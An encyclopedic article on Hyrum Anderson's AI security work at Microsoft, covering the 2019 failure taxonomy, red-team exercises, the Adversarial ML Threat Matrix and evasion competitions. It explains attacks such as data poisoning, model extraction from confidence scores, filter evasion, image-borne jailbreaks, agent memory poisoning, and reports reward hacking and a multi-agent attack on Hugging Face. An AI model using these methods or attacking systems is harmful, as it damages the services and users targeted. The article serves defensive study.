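# Hyrum Anderson at Microsoft: AI red teaming, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and Counterfit

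## Anderson's role at Microsoft and the 2019 taxonomy of machine learning failures

Hyrum Anderson is an engineer who works on the security of machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. From about the start of 2020 until 2022, he was Principal Architect of Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, a small Microsoft group he led with Ram Shankar Siva Kumar. The group worked on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers make machine learning systems fail and how defenders can stop them. Its AI red team attacked Microsoft's own AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The group also contributed to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a 2020 public catalogue of attacks, and released Counterfit, a testing tool that Will Pearce, who worked on Anderson's team, had first built for himself.

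### Anderson's career and the question of credit

Anderson came to security from signal processing. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Washington and did research at national laboratories before joining the security company Mandiant as a data scientist. He says his managers there did not quite know what to do with a data scientist at the time. He later became chief scientist at Endgame, another security company. From about 2015 he studied how attackers could get past an anti-malware product if they knew it was a machine learning model. In *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an episode of the Microsoft podcast Security Unlocked, he mentioned using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in his research to produce malware variants that a detector would miss.

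According to The Org, a site that lists careers, Anderson joined Microsoft in 2020 and moved to Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, in 2022. He became its chief technology officer and now works for Cisco, which bought the company. Cisco's author page *Hyrum Anderson*, with articles up to August 2025, lists him as "Director", while Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts*, apparently the later of the two, lists him as Senior Director of AI and Security.

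Biographies disagree more seriously about who founded Microsoft's AI red team. The Cisco page credits Anderson. Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson* uses the weaker verb "organized" and adds that he chaired the team's governing board, and Splunk's page calls him a founding member. On another Microsoft podcast, Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023), the host introduced Siva Kumar as the founder, with Anderson also a guest on the episode. Siva Kumar recalled there that he was putting the team together in 2019. A Microsoft summary of its security history dates the team's formation to 2018.

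In June 2021, Anderson said that Siva Kumar had championed the effort inside Microsoft for several years, and that he himself had joined about eighteen months earlier to help lead it. Siva Kumar therefore began the work. Anderson can still fairly be called a founding member, because he supplied the machine learning knowledge in an early exercise, before the team had a specialist like Pearce. He and Siva Kumar had been collaborating since about 2016 or 2017, when they worked for different companies.

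Anderson did not write the document that gave the group much of its vocabulary. It appeared in November 2019, shortly before he arrived.

### Failures with an attacker and failures without one

By 2019, researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine learning, but Microsoft wrote in *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019) that their inconsistent vocabulary had limited the usefulness of this research. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) offered a shared set of names for software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover worked at Microsoft, David O'Brien and Salome Viljoen at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Kendra Albert at Harvard Law School. They tried a first version with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, and noticed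 that developers and lawyers kept translating machine learning failures into software attacks they already knew, such as data theft.

A failure mode is a way in which a machine learning system goes wrong. Siva Kumar and colleagues call a failure intentional when an adversary is trying to subvert the system to get a wrong answer, to infer private training data or to steal the underlying algorithm. They call a failure unintentional when the system, with no adversary involved, produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe.

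The taxonomy lists six unintentional failures. Two concern systems trained by reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, the system earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend, because the stated reward and the true goal differ. With side effects, the system reaches its goal but damages its surroundings, like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody penalised it for doing so. The other four arise when conditions in use differ from those in training or testing. In an example of distributional shift, an agent that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation walked into it after researchers moved the lava slightly. Common corruption, such as fog or noise in a picture, makes image recognition worse. Natural adversarial examples are ordinary, unaltered inputs that happen to fool a model. Finally, developers may never have tested the system in realistic conditions, for instance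 with a stop sign that the wind has knocked down. The definition of an unintentional failure fits the cleaning robot better than the foggy photograph, where the model's answer is just wrong.

The eleven attacks are easiest to understand when grouped by what the attacker controls. Some attackers control only the inputs to a trained model. In an evasion attack, which the 2019 taxonomy calls a perturbation attack, they change an input to get the answer they want, for example by adding noise to a normal X-ray so that the model classifies it as abnormal. They can also fool the model with a physical object, such as patterned glasses that defeat face recognition. In a reprogramming attack, they craft inputs that make the model perform a new task, as researchers did when they made an image classifier count squares.

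Other attacks use queries to extract information about a model or its training data. Model stealing, also called model extraction, means building a working copy of a model from its answers. Model inversion recovers private features of the training data and can even reconstruct a recognisable face. Membership inference establishes whether a particular person's record was in that data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model later behaves wrongly.

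The remaining four attacks come through suppliers and components. A malicious provider can recover a customer's training data or deliver a backdoored model that behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. An attacker can tamper with a model in a public repository before others download it, or exploit an ordinary bug in the software around the model.

### Two attacks in numbers

For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked what it harms, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker breaks any access rules.

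In the first study, *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned the training data of models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from demographic details, genetic markers and other medication. Their strongest attack chooses poisoned records to maximize the errors of a model fitted to the clean and poisoned records together. The algorithm adjusts each poisoned record slightly in the direction that increases the error, refits the model, and repeats until the error stops growing. With 8% of the training data poisoned, the recommended dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. With 20% poisoned, the corresponding change for one type of model was 139.31%.

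These experiments used a research dataset, and the same paper describes a defence that repeatedly fits the model, sets aside the records that fit worst, and refits. This kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) is a later study of the same drug with only 2% of the data poisoned. In it, a related defence again sharply reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable dose.

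The second example is a stolen credit model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) exploited the precise confidence values that commercial services returned with every answer. Stealing a simple model, logistic regression, takes only school algebra. If the service returns confidence p for an input x, then ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β, where the weights w and the constant β are unknown to the attacker. Each query yields one linear equation. A model with d input features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries will usually reveal all of them.

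This method does not work on decision trees, which sort an input through a series of branching tests. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence value to identify the path an input had taken, and searched for inputs that took new paths. On the BigML service, they used 1,150 queries over 631 seconds to copy a tree that rates people as good or bad credit risks. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. A thousand queries there could cost as little as ten cents. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts. Withholding the confidence values slowed such attacks, which in some cases needed up to 100 times as many queries, but did not prevent them.

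### Harm, knowledge and access

Siva Kumar and colleagues classify harm by the traditional triad of computer security: confidentiality (only authorised people can see the system's parts), integrity (only authorised people can modify it) and availability (authorised people can use it). Model stealing harms confidentiality and poisoning harms integrity. They also count evasion as a harm to integrity, which stretches the definition slightly, since the attacker modifies an input, not the system.

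The 2019 taxonomy distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only send queries and see the answers, from white-box attackers, who know the algorithm or can inspect the model. Researchers define these terms differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues label the warfarin attack black-box, but the black-box attacker Jagielski and colleagues describe knows the learning algorithm and the features, and lacks only the original training data and the fitted parameters. That attacker is white-box by the 2019 definition. Comparing two studies of "black-box" attacks therefore requires checking what each attacker was allowed to know.

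In seven of the taxonomy's eleven attacks, the attacker violates no technical rule of access or authorisation. Someone who steals a model sends the same kind of queries as a paying customer, and someone who poisons a chatbot that learns from Twitter needs only a Twitter account. The other four are the attacks made through suppliers and components.

This matters to lawyers because anti-hacking law is largely about access. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation, and it is hard to say that a customer who sends permitted queries has done either. The "no" is a technical judgement, not a legal opinion, and a service's terms of use might still forbid the conduct. A "yes" doesn't settle the legal question either. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that tampering with a model in a public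 repository looked like a technical violation, but they still listed as open questions whether the statute covers it, whether the repository has failed in a duty of care, and whether a developer who unknowingly used the model is liable to customers.

Incident responders have a related difficulty, because they usually work from signs of a break-in, such as a stolen password or an exploited bug, and an attack on a machine learning system may leave none. An attacker can also prepare an evasion attack offline against a substitute model, so there may be no suspicious traffic to find.

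### What Microsoft built on the taxonomy

Microsoft turned the list into two working documents, both dated November 2019. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to threat modelling, the practice of working out before release how someone might attack a product. It begins with questions for a design review, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" It then gives a severity and the nearest conventional attack for each of the eleven attacks, and defences for most of them.

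| Attack | Breaks access rules? | Nearest conventional attack | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (perturbation) | No | Remote elevation of privilege, or temporary denial of service | Critical or important, by variant |
| Poisoning | No | Trojaned host, or denial of service | Critical if targeted, otherwise important |
| Model inversion | No | Covert disclosure of information | Important; critical for sensitive personal data |
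| Membership inference | No | Data privacy | None: a privacy matter |
| Model stealing | No | Tampering or disclosure (marked with a question mark) | Important for security models, otherwise moderate |
| Reprogramming | No | Abuse of an account | Important to critical |
| Physical adversarial example | No | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| Provider recovers training data | Yes | Targeted disclosure of information | Important for personal data, otherwise moderate |
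| Supply chain attack | Yes | Compromised third-party component | Critical |
| Backdoor | Yes | Compromised security component or update | Critical |
| Exploited software dependency | Yes | Compromised open-source component | Up to critical |

The third column describes new failures in terms of old ones, as the 2019 taxonomy described developers and lawyers doing. This is probably unavoidable for triage, because a response team has to rank a model failure against every other bug in the queue. But the parallels are loose. Marshall and colleagues write that evasion is not necessarily an access violation or an elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have), yet they give elevation of privilege as its parallel, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model.

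The other document is the "bug bar", a scale that Microsoft's responders use to decide how serious a reported flaw is. Its machine learning supplement, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), covers only malicious behaviour, so it omits the six unintentional failures. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft also changed its development process across the company so that every engineer building a machine learning system had a threat model to work from before release. This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures on how many teams used the guide or what they found.

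Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) welcomed the documents but asked for names and version numbers so that people could discuss such models more precisely. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) announced a newer severity scale for flaws in AI products, and the old bug bar now refers readers to it.

### Cases that strain the categories

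The list sorts its eleven attacks by method, setting and culprit, so a single incident can easily belong under two headings. A physical adversarial example is an evasion attack carried out on an object instead of a file, and Marshall and colleagues offer no separate defence for it beyond fixing the model and the layers beneath it. It is worth listing separately because coloured light on a stop sign can send a car through a junction. Backdoors overlap with poisoning, since a supplier can plant one by tampering with the training data. The two entries differ in who carried out the attack and what contract they had with the victim, which a lawyer needs to know even if an engineer may not.

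Tay is the best-known example. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users got it to produce racist messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify the incident as poisoning because Tay trained on its past conversations. Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* adds that the attackers exploited a "repeat after me" function, which could make Tay repeat offensive messages without any poisoning. That function was a design fault that realistic testing ought to have caught, so Tay was both an intentional and an unintentional failure.

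Training data can also be bad without an attacker. Siva Kumar has described how Unity, which makes software for video games, accidentally trained a model on bad data, had to discard it, and lost millions of dollars. A poisoning attack does the same damage, but none of the taxonomy's six unintentional failures covers this case.

In 2021, Anderson raised a different puzzle about people who want to post forbidden material on a social network and look for wordings or disguises that the filter misses. Many of them don't know that the filter is a machine learning model. This is still an intentional failure under the 2019 definition, because they mean to defeat the filter, and their method is a crude form of evasion. But the taxonomy's published examples come almost entirely from research laboratories, so a responder who had learned from them might classify the same conduct as ordinary abuse.

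### The 2025 taxonomy and its 2026 revision

Language models that act as agents, using tools and remembering earlier work, required a new list of failures. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents this list as a continuation of the 2019 effort. Pete Bryan led the work and Siva Kumar contributed; Anderson had left Microsoft three years earlier. The 2019 taxonomy divided failures mainly by whether an attacker was present. The new one separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society, for instance when a system serves some people worse than others. It also separates failures unique to agents from known ones, such as bias, that matter more in agents. Sorting by harm makes room for accidents like Unity's, although Tay would still fall into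 both the security and safety categories, because users tampered with the system and the public saw the result.

Poisoning changes most in this scheme. In 2019 the attacker had to reach the training data, but an agent with a memory can store a malicious instruction and act on it later without retraining. In Microsoft's case study, an attacker corrupts an agent's memory to extract data.

A second version followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of attacks on working agents confirmed some predictions in the first version, which was largely a forecast, and falsified others. The revision adds seven failure modes, including two that concern the tools agents load from outside. A compromised component can now carry instructions in plain English, without any change to code, and the protocols that connect agents to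 tools can also have weaknesses. Three more involve what an agent reads or sees. An attacker can redirect the agent's goal while appearing to serve the legitimate task, bias a long session with something planted early, or hide instructions in an image or screen that looks harmless to a person. In another, one agent misrepresents its identity or permissions to a second agent to gain powers it should not have.

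The seventh, disclosure of an agent's capabilities and architecture, complicates the 2019 question about what an attacker knows. An agent that lists its tools, and the conditions under which it asks a human for approval, gives a black-box attacker much of what a white-box attacker has, whereas a chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions mostly causes embarrassment. Many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's testers depended on such details, which the testers often obtained just by asking the agent.

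## AI red teaming at Microsoft and the difference between risk and threat

A company with a list of possible failures still needs to know which ones an attacker could cause in its own systems. One way to find out is red teaming, in which an independent security team attacks the systems by any means it can. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* how this complements threat modelling. The danger of an attack depends on how much damage it would do and how likely it is. Developers estimate the damage when they model threats, and a red team helps to judge the likelihood by trying the attack.

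The same Microsoft employees wrote in early 2020 that Facebook had been the first company to start an AI red team, and that others had not yet explored the idea. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that its own team dates from 2018. But Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams, so the date may depend on when one starts calling the work AI red teaming.

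Red teams ordinarily look for mistakes in code or configuration. But an AI model can give a disastrous answer while all the software around it works correctly, so testers have to search for inputs that produce one. Attackers also have reason to steal the model file and the training data, because anyone who has them can run that search in private. AI systems are harder to repair, too. Anderson said on Security Unlocked in 2021 that engineers know how to patch an ordinary vulnerability, but that what it means to patch an AI system is "a really gnarly issue".

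### The exercise on an Azure service

In one early exercise, testers set out to disrupt an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, they first gathered information about the model, then used a valid account to find the model file and the training data they needed. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that they copied data out.

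The team then searched methodically offline for adversarial examples, inputs that make a model give the wrong answer. *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of MITRE's later record, describes this as a white-box search, since the testers now had the model. They submitted the examples to the live service through an exposed API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), confirmed that the examples worked there too, and replayed them to disrupt the service.

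Anderson apparently discussed the same exercise in a February 2021 talk. According to SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of a press report on the talk, the model assigned hardware in response to requests from cloud customers, and the adversarial examples could cause a denial of service. The summary also recommends checking that such a model does not allocate too many resources, which suggests that the attack could make the model reserve so much hardware that little remained for anyone else.

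The 2019 taxonomy classifies evasion as an attack that breaks no access rules, but this evasion depended on files that the testers reached through an account. The account gave them access to the model and the data, which turned a black-box problem into a white-box one. Without that access, the team would have had to experiment on the live service, where somebody might have noticed the queries.

Anderson's account of how the team divided the work fits these steps. In his first red team exercise at Microsoft, parts of which the company had made public, he was the machine learning person "going for a ride with the Azure red team". He described what a model would probably look like, and two teammates, whom he called Kathy and Susie, found it. He worked out how to break it, and they completed the operation. He called himself a one-trick pony among very good conventional testers. By June 2021,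 Will Pearce could run a whole engagement alone because he understood both network attacks and machine learning. The team would ask a product's owners for their worst nightmare and then try to make it happen.

### Thousands of papers, few defences

The February talk was at Enigma, a USENIX Association security conference. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) contrasted more than 2,300 research papers from a six-year period with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. He saw three gaps: models received little security attention unless they were part of a full security product, most organisations that worried about model security had no idea where to begin, and academic tools often failed to meet business needs.

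Anderson's main lesson from the red team exercise was that access control and permissions, which protect any computer system, were still the most important safeguard for machine learning. One exercise is weak evidence for such a general claim, although the Azure case shows clearly why it might hold. He also warned that attackers could still find a path to a model inside a company's network and cause trouble further along in the system. In 2023, on Afternoon Cyber Tea, he was still advising companies to start with basic security hygiene, such as deciding which data an AI system may trust and what it may do automatically.

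The figure of almost 90% came from the 2020 paper by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, which Anderson did not co-write. They interviewed 28 organisations, choosing only those with fairly mature investments in machine learning. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. Ten of the 28 worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and the rest ranged from banking to food processing. At each organisation the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

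Siva Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools. Their detailed results give 22 out of 25, excluding three government organisations that did not give a satisfactory answer. Both fractions are almost 90%, but the first apparently counts those three as lacking the tools. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst called such attacks "futuristic" and worried more about targeted phishing and malware. Many analysts assumed that popular software libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted attacks on models.

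The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and six model stealing, while only two chose adversarial examples, the method that had worked on Azure. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one attack.)

Percentages from this sample cannot be generalised to industry as a whole. The sample left out startups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and leaned heavily towards fields where security matters. That last bias may have made the results look too good, since a cybersecurity company ought to know more about attacks than a translation service. The answers also don't measure how often attacks happen, because an organisation that cannot detect attacks on its models cannot count them.

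A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), used an anonymous questionnaire to ask individual practitioners why they thought particular attacks relevant or irrelevant. Their reasons included business, financial and even ethical concerns. This complicates the earlier result, because an organisation may lack defences through ignorance or because it has judged the attacks unlikely. There is also evidence of ignorance in interviews by Boenisch and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), in which practitioners had little awareness of the threats because their employers put functionality ahead of security.

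### Anderson's distinction

In June 2021, the hosts of Security Unlocked asked Anderson when attackers would start using adversarial machine learning regularly. He first distinguished risk from threat, using "risk" for a weakness that someone could exploit and "threat" for an adversary who does exploit it. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues define risk differently, since they include likelihood in it.

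Anderson argues that the risk is everywhere, because deployed models have exploitable weaknesses whether or not anyone attacks them, but that the threat exists in niches such as content moderation, fraud and security, where people gain something by getting past a model. These people, including those who disguise forbidden posts, often do not care that the obstacle is a model. They were not yet widely using the algorithmic methods common in research laboratories, although free software for the purpose already existed. Anderson's explanation was economic, in that someone who can get a forbidden post past a filter by guessing has no reason to run an elaborate search.

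Anderson expected that as defenders blocked the easy guesses, algorithmic methods would become easier by comparison and attackers would turn to them. He did not know whether this would take one year or five, and he thought guessing would never disappear. He recommended that defenders work on risk management at once, but thought it was too early to build detection for attacks that nobody had yet seen, since attackers would choose different ones.

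The weak point is Anderson's claim that he and his colleagues had not seen algorithmic attacks widely used. The *Case Studies Page*, to which his group contributed, warns that production systems often have "little to no logging and alerting" for their models, and Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues likewise wrote that security analysts had no view into machine learning environments. A sophisticated attack could therefore easily go unseen. The economic argument doesn't depend on sightings, however, and it explains why such attacks would be rare even if monitoring were perfect.

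Microsoft announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix eight months before the interview, under a headline that described attacks on machine learning systems as "more common than you think". The announcement reports a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years but doesn't give a number. Some of its other evidence concerns risk in Anderson's sense, such as the first entry for a machine learning component in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Researchers, not criminals, found that flaw. The announcement also quotes a prediction by the consultancy Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples, but the total number of attacks is unknown.

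The headline and Anderson's view are compatible if "attacks" includes every case of a spammer rewording a message to get past a filter. The headline would have misled readers who took it to mean that criminals were using the methods in those 2,300 papers.

### The evasion competition

In 2019 Anderson and Zoltan Balazs, a security researcher, started the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which let Anderson watch people attack models under controlled conditions. Contestants received working malware and had to disguise it so that machine learning detectors would classify it as harmless. The organisers ran each disguised file in an isolated environment to check that it still worked.

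The 2020 contest had three detectors, one that contestants could inspect and two that were black boxes. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that there were about 60 registrations, but only five people got working malware past at least one model. The winners, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, got past all three detectors. They encrypted the malware with a simple cipher and added references to system functions that the program never used, a trick the organisers had recommended. Later they replaced the cipher with Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain text. They had an advantage because they had entered one of the black-box detectors themselves in the defenders' contest.

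Afterwards Balazs ran ten of the files through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products. On average, 79% of the products detected the original malware and 62% detected the winners' version. When he packed the originals into self-extracting archives with WinRAR, a common compression program, detection fell to 53%, lower than for the winning entry, though ten files is a small sample.

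The 2021 competition, which Siva Kumar also helped organise, added a phishing track. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that web pages are easier to modify than malware, so more people could take part. Contestants had to change a page's code without changing how it looked. More than 120 people registered for the competition, and CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that four got perfect scores on phishing. Most contestants needed only five to eight queries for each success. Malware was harder, and nobody evaded every detector with every sample. The best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions.

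These results support Anderson's point that people who know their field can defeat a model without elaborate algorithms. But the contest rules favoured simpler methods. In 2020 the organisers broke ties in favour of whoever had used fewer queries, and automated black-box searches usually need many. Contestants also got the detector's verdict on each attempt, which a criminal may not get.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

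Many attacks in the research literature rely on gradients. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would alter a model's answer, so an attacker who can compute it knows which change to make next. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial machine learning a low priority. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

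In a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues described a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, that found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found old tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

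This is better evidence than the competition, because the pages came from criminals. But the researchers looked only at pages the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would have missed any attack good enough to make it misclassify a page with high confidence.

They also examined how real systems are built. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, some with machine learning and some without, and the first layers were meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries. Spammers had to get past every layer, and the system gave them no immediate feedback they could learn from. Research rarely reproduced such conditions. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave the cost of an attack or defence in money. None counted human effort, which can matter more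 than the number of queries. In the 2021 phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last.

The title goes further than the evidence. The closing slides say "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. The view that they don't persists in some areas. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders normally can't see such a detector's gradients or query it.

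### Red teaming generative AI

Microsoft's testers reached a similar conclusion after Anderson had left. In a 2023 exercise, they examined what an attacker could do to AI systems using only conventional hacking skills. They hid malicious code in a model file by misusing a function meant for mathematical expressions, so that loading the model also loaded the malware.

By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them, including "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In one test, a model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. In another operation, the testers combined several weaknesses. They used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's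 internal functions, hid instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. A third product had an ordinary software flaw rather than one specific to AI. Its outdated video-processing component could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

Bullwinkel and colleagues prefer simple methods for much the same reasons as Anderson. Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, while persuading a model to ignore its safety training takes few resources. No defence is perfect, so security means making an attack cost more than it is worth. Their agreement with Anderson is not fully independent, because they cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and Siva Kumar is one of Bullwinkel's co-authors. A red team's success with simple methods also demonstrates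 a risk without establishing what criminals do.

By then, red teaming had also widened to include tests with no attacker. A red team might imitate an ordinary user in distress, or check whether an image generator draws every boss as a man. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that the term had become vague, and that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". The Azure exercise, by contrast, had a named target and a definite goal, so the team could tell whether it had succeeded.

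### Anderson's forecast of attacks by AI

In the same 2021 interview, the hosts asked Anderson about attacks carried out by AI systems. He said he would not raise any alarm about AI systems effectively swarming networks, which he thought was "five plus years away". He was far more concerned about human attackers who used machine learning to work faster, for example to choose the most promising phishing targets.

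According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents joined a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That was five years and about a month after the interview, so Anderson's forecast was narrowly correct. Because he had set no latest date, only an earlier attack could have proved him wrong. His ranking of the dangers has held up less well. He assumed the attacker was a person with limited time who looks for the easiest way in, but hundreds of agents working together can try methods that such a person would find too laborious.

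## The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and its successor, MITRE ATLAS

Other organisations can learn from a red team's exercise only if the team describes it in terms they understand. Security analysts already had such terms for attacks on ordinary computer networks. They came from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour first released in 2015 by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE published a similar catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

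ATT&CK is a large table. Each column is a tactic, an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network or staying there. The cells below it are techniques for achieving that aim. The initial access column, for instance, includes phishing and the use of a valid account. After a break-in, analysts can mark the techniques the intruder used, compare them with earlier intrusions, and check which ones their monitoring would miss. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations".

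Microsoft and MITRE copied this form because their intended readers already knew it. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites an October 2020 survey by UC Berkeley and the security company McAfee, which found that more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response. Microsoft regarded attacks on machine learning as a problem for security staff and wanted analysts to study them without having to learn a new framework.

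### Tactics and techniques in the first version

The first version had seven tactics.

| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Some of the techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the model | Read papers and press releases; collect similar data; copy the model through its API |
| Initial access | Get into the system | Phishing; a valid account; a compromised supplier of data or models |
| Execution | Run code | Get the victim to load an unsafe model file |
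| Persistence | Keep access | Change account permissions; plant code in cloud images |
| Model evasion | Make the model answer wrongly | Evasion attack; poisoning attack |
| Exfiltration | Take out data or models | Copy the model through its API; take files from insecure storage |
| Impact | Do the final damage | Cause errors until users lose confidence; encrypt data for ransom |

A MITRE (2020) draft from 29 September explains two differences from ATT&CK. First, the tactics apply to the machine learning part of a company's network, so "persistence" means persistence in that part. Second, the techniques are colour-coded. Orange ones are specific to machine learning, while white ones, such as phishing, come directly from ATT&CK and work against any system. The designers added the colours after finding that some attackers used only ordinary techniques, some only machine learning techniques,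 and some both, as the red team did in the Azure exercise.

One technique can serve several aims, so MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* describes copying a model through its API twice, first as a way to learn about a target and later as a way to take something valuable. According to the same page, the matrix is a first attempt that covers only known attacks and prescribes no definitive defences. It also doesn't rank risks, so an analyst could use it to describe attacks but not to prioritise them.

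The MITRE project page credits 43 people from 12 organisations, including 21 people at Microsoft. Anderson is second in the Microsoft list, after Siva Kumar and before Will Pearce. The other organisations include Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and the University of Toronto. The page doesn't describe anyone's role, but the September draft lists Siva Kumar and Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE as the contacts for private questions, which suggests they coordinated the work.

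### Copying an email filter in order to defeat it

Pearce and Nick Landers supplied the clearest example of a machine learning attack in the matrix. In 2019 they showed how to get past the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. The public register of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634. According to the *Case Studies Page*, the attack had four stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** Proofpoint's system wrote its model's scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Pearce and Landers collected these scores.
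2. **Copying.** They used the scores to build their own version of the model.
3. **Offline evasion.** They searched algorithmically for samples that got past the copy.
4. **Live evasion.** They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that received favourable scores from the real filter.

The second stage makes the third practical because an attacker can query a private copy without limit. The fourth stage works because inputs that fool a copy often fool the original too, a property called transferability. *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML* (Pearce, 2021) lists transferability and control over all inputs among the advantages of copying, and calls building a functionally equivalent model "the most fundamental attack primitive".

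When Microsoft announced the matrix, it reported more generally that model stealing leads to evasion and is not the attacker's end goal. In a second case that supports this finding, Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song queried public translation services, trained a substitute model on the answers, and used it to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran drop sentences or produce vulgar words. Leaked scores therefore matter to a defender even when nobody would want to buy the model. The matrix's designers planned to add advice on giving confidence scores with fewer digits, although Tramèr and colleagues had already found that withholding the scores only slows model stealing.

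The finding doesn't hold in every case, though. Both cases come from researchers who set out to demonstrate evasion, but a commercial rival might want the copy itself. The matrix allows for this by including stolen intellectual property among its techniques. In another of its cases, researchers rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public documentation and released the result, with no evasion involved.

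### The Clearview AI case

Clearview AI, a face recognition company, lost control of its data without any attack on a model. The company had password-protected its source code repository but misconfigured it so that anyone could register an account. Mossab Hussein, a security researcher, registered one and found production credentials, copies of the company's applications and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples.

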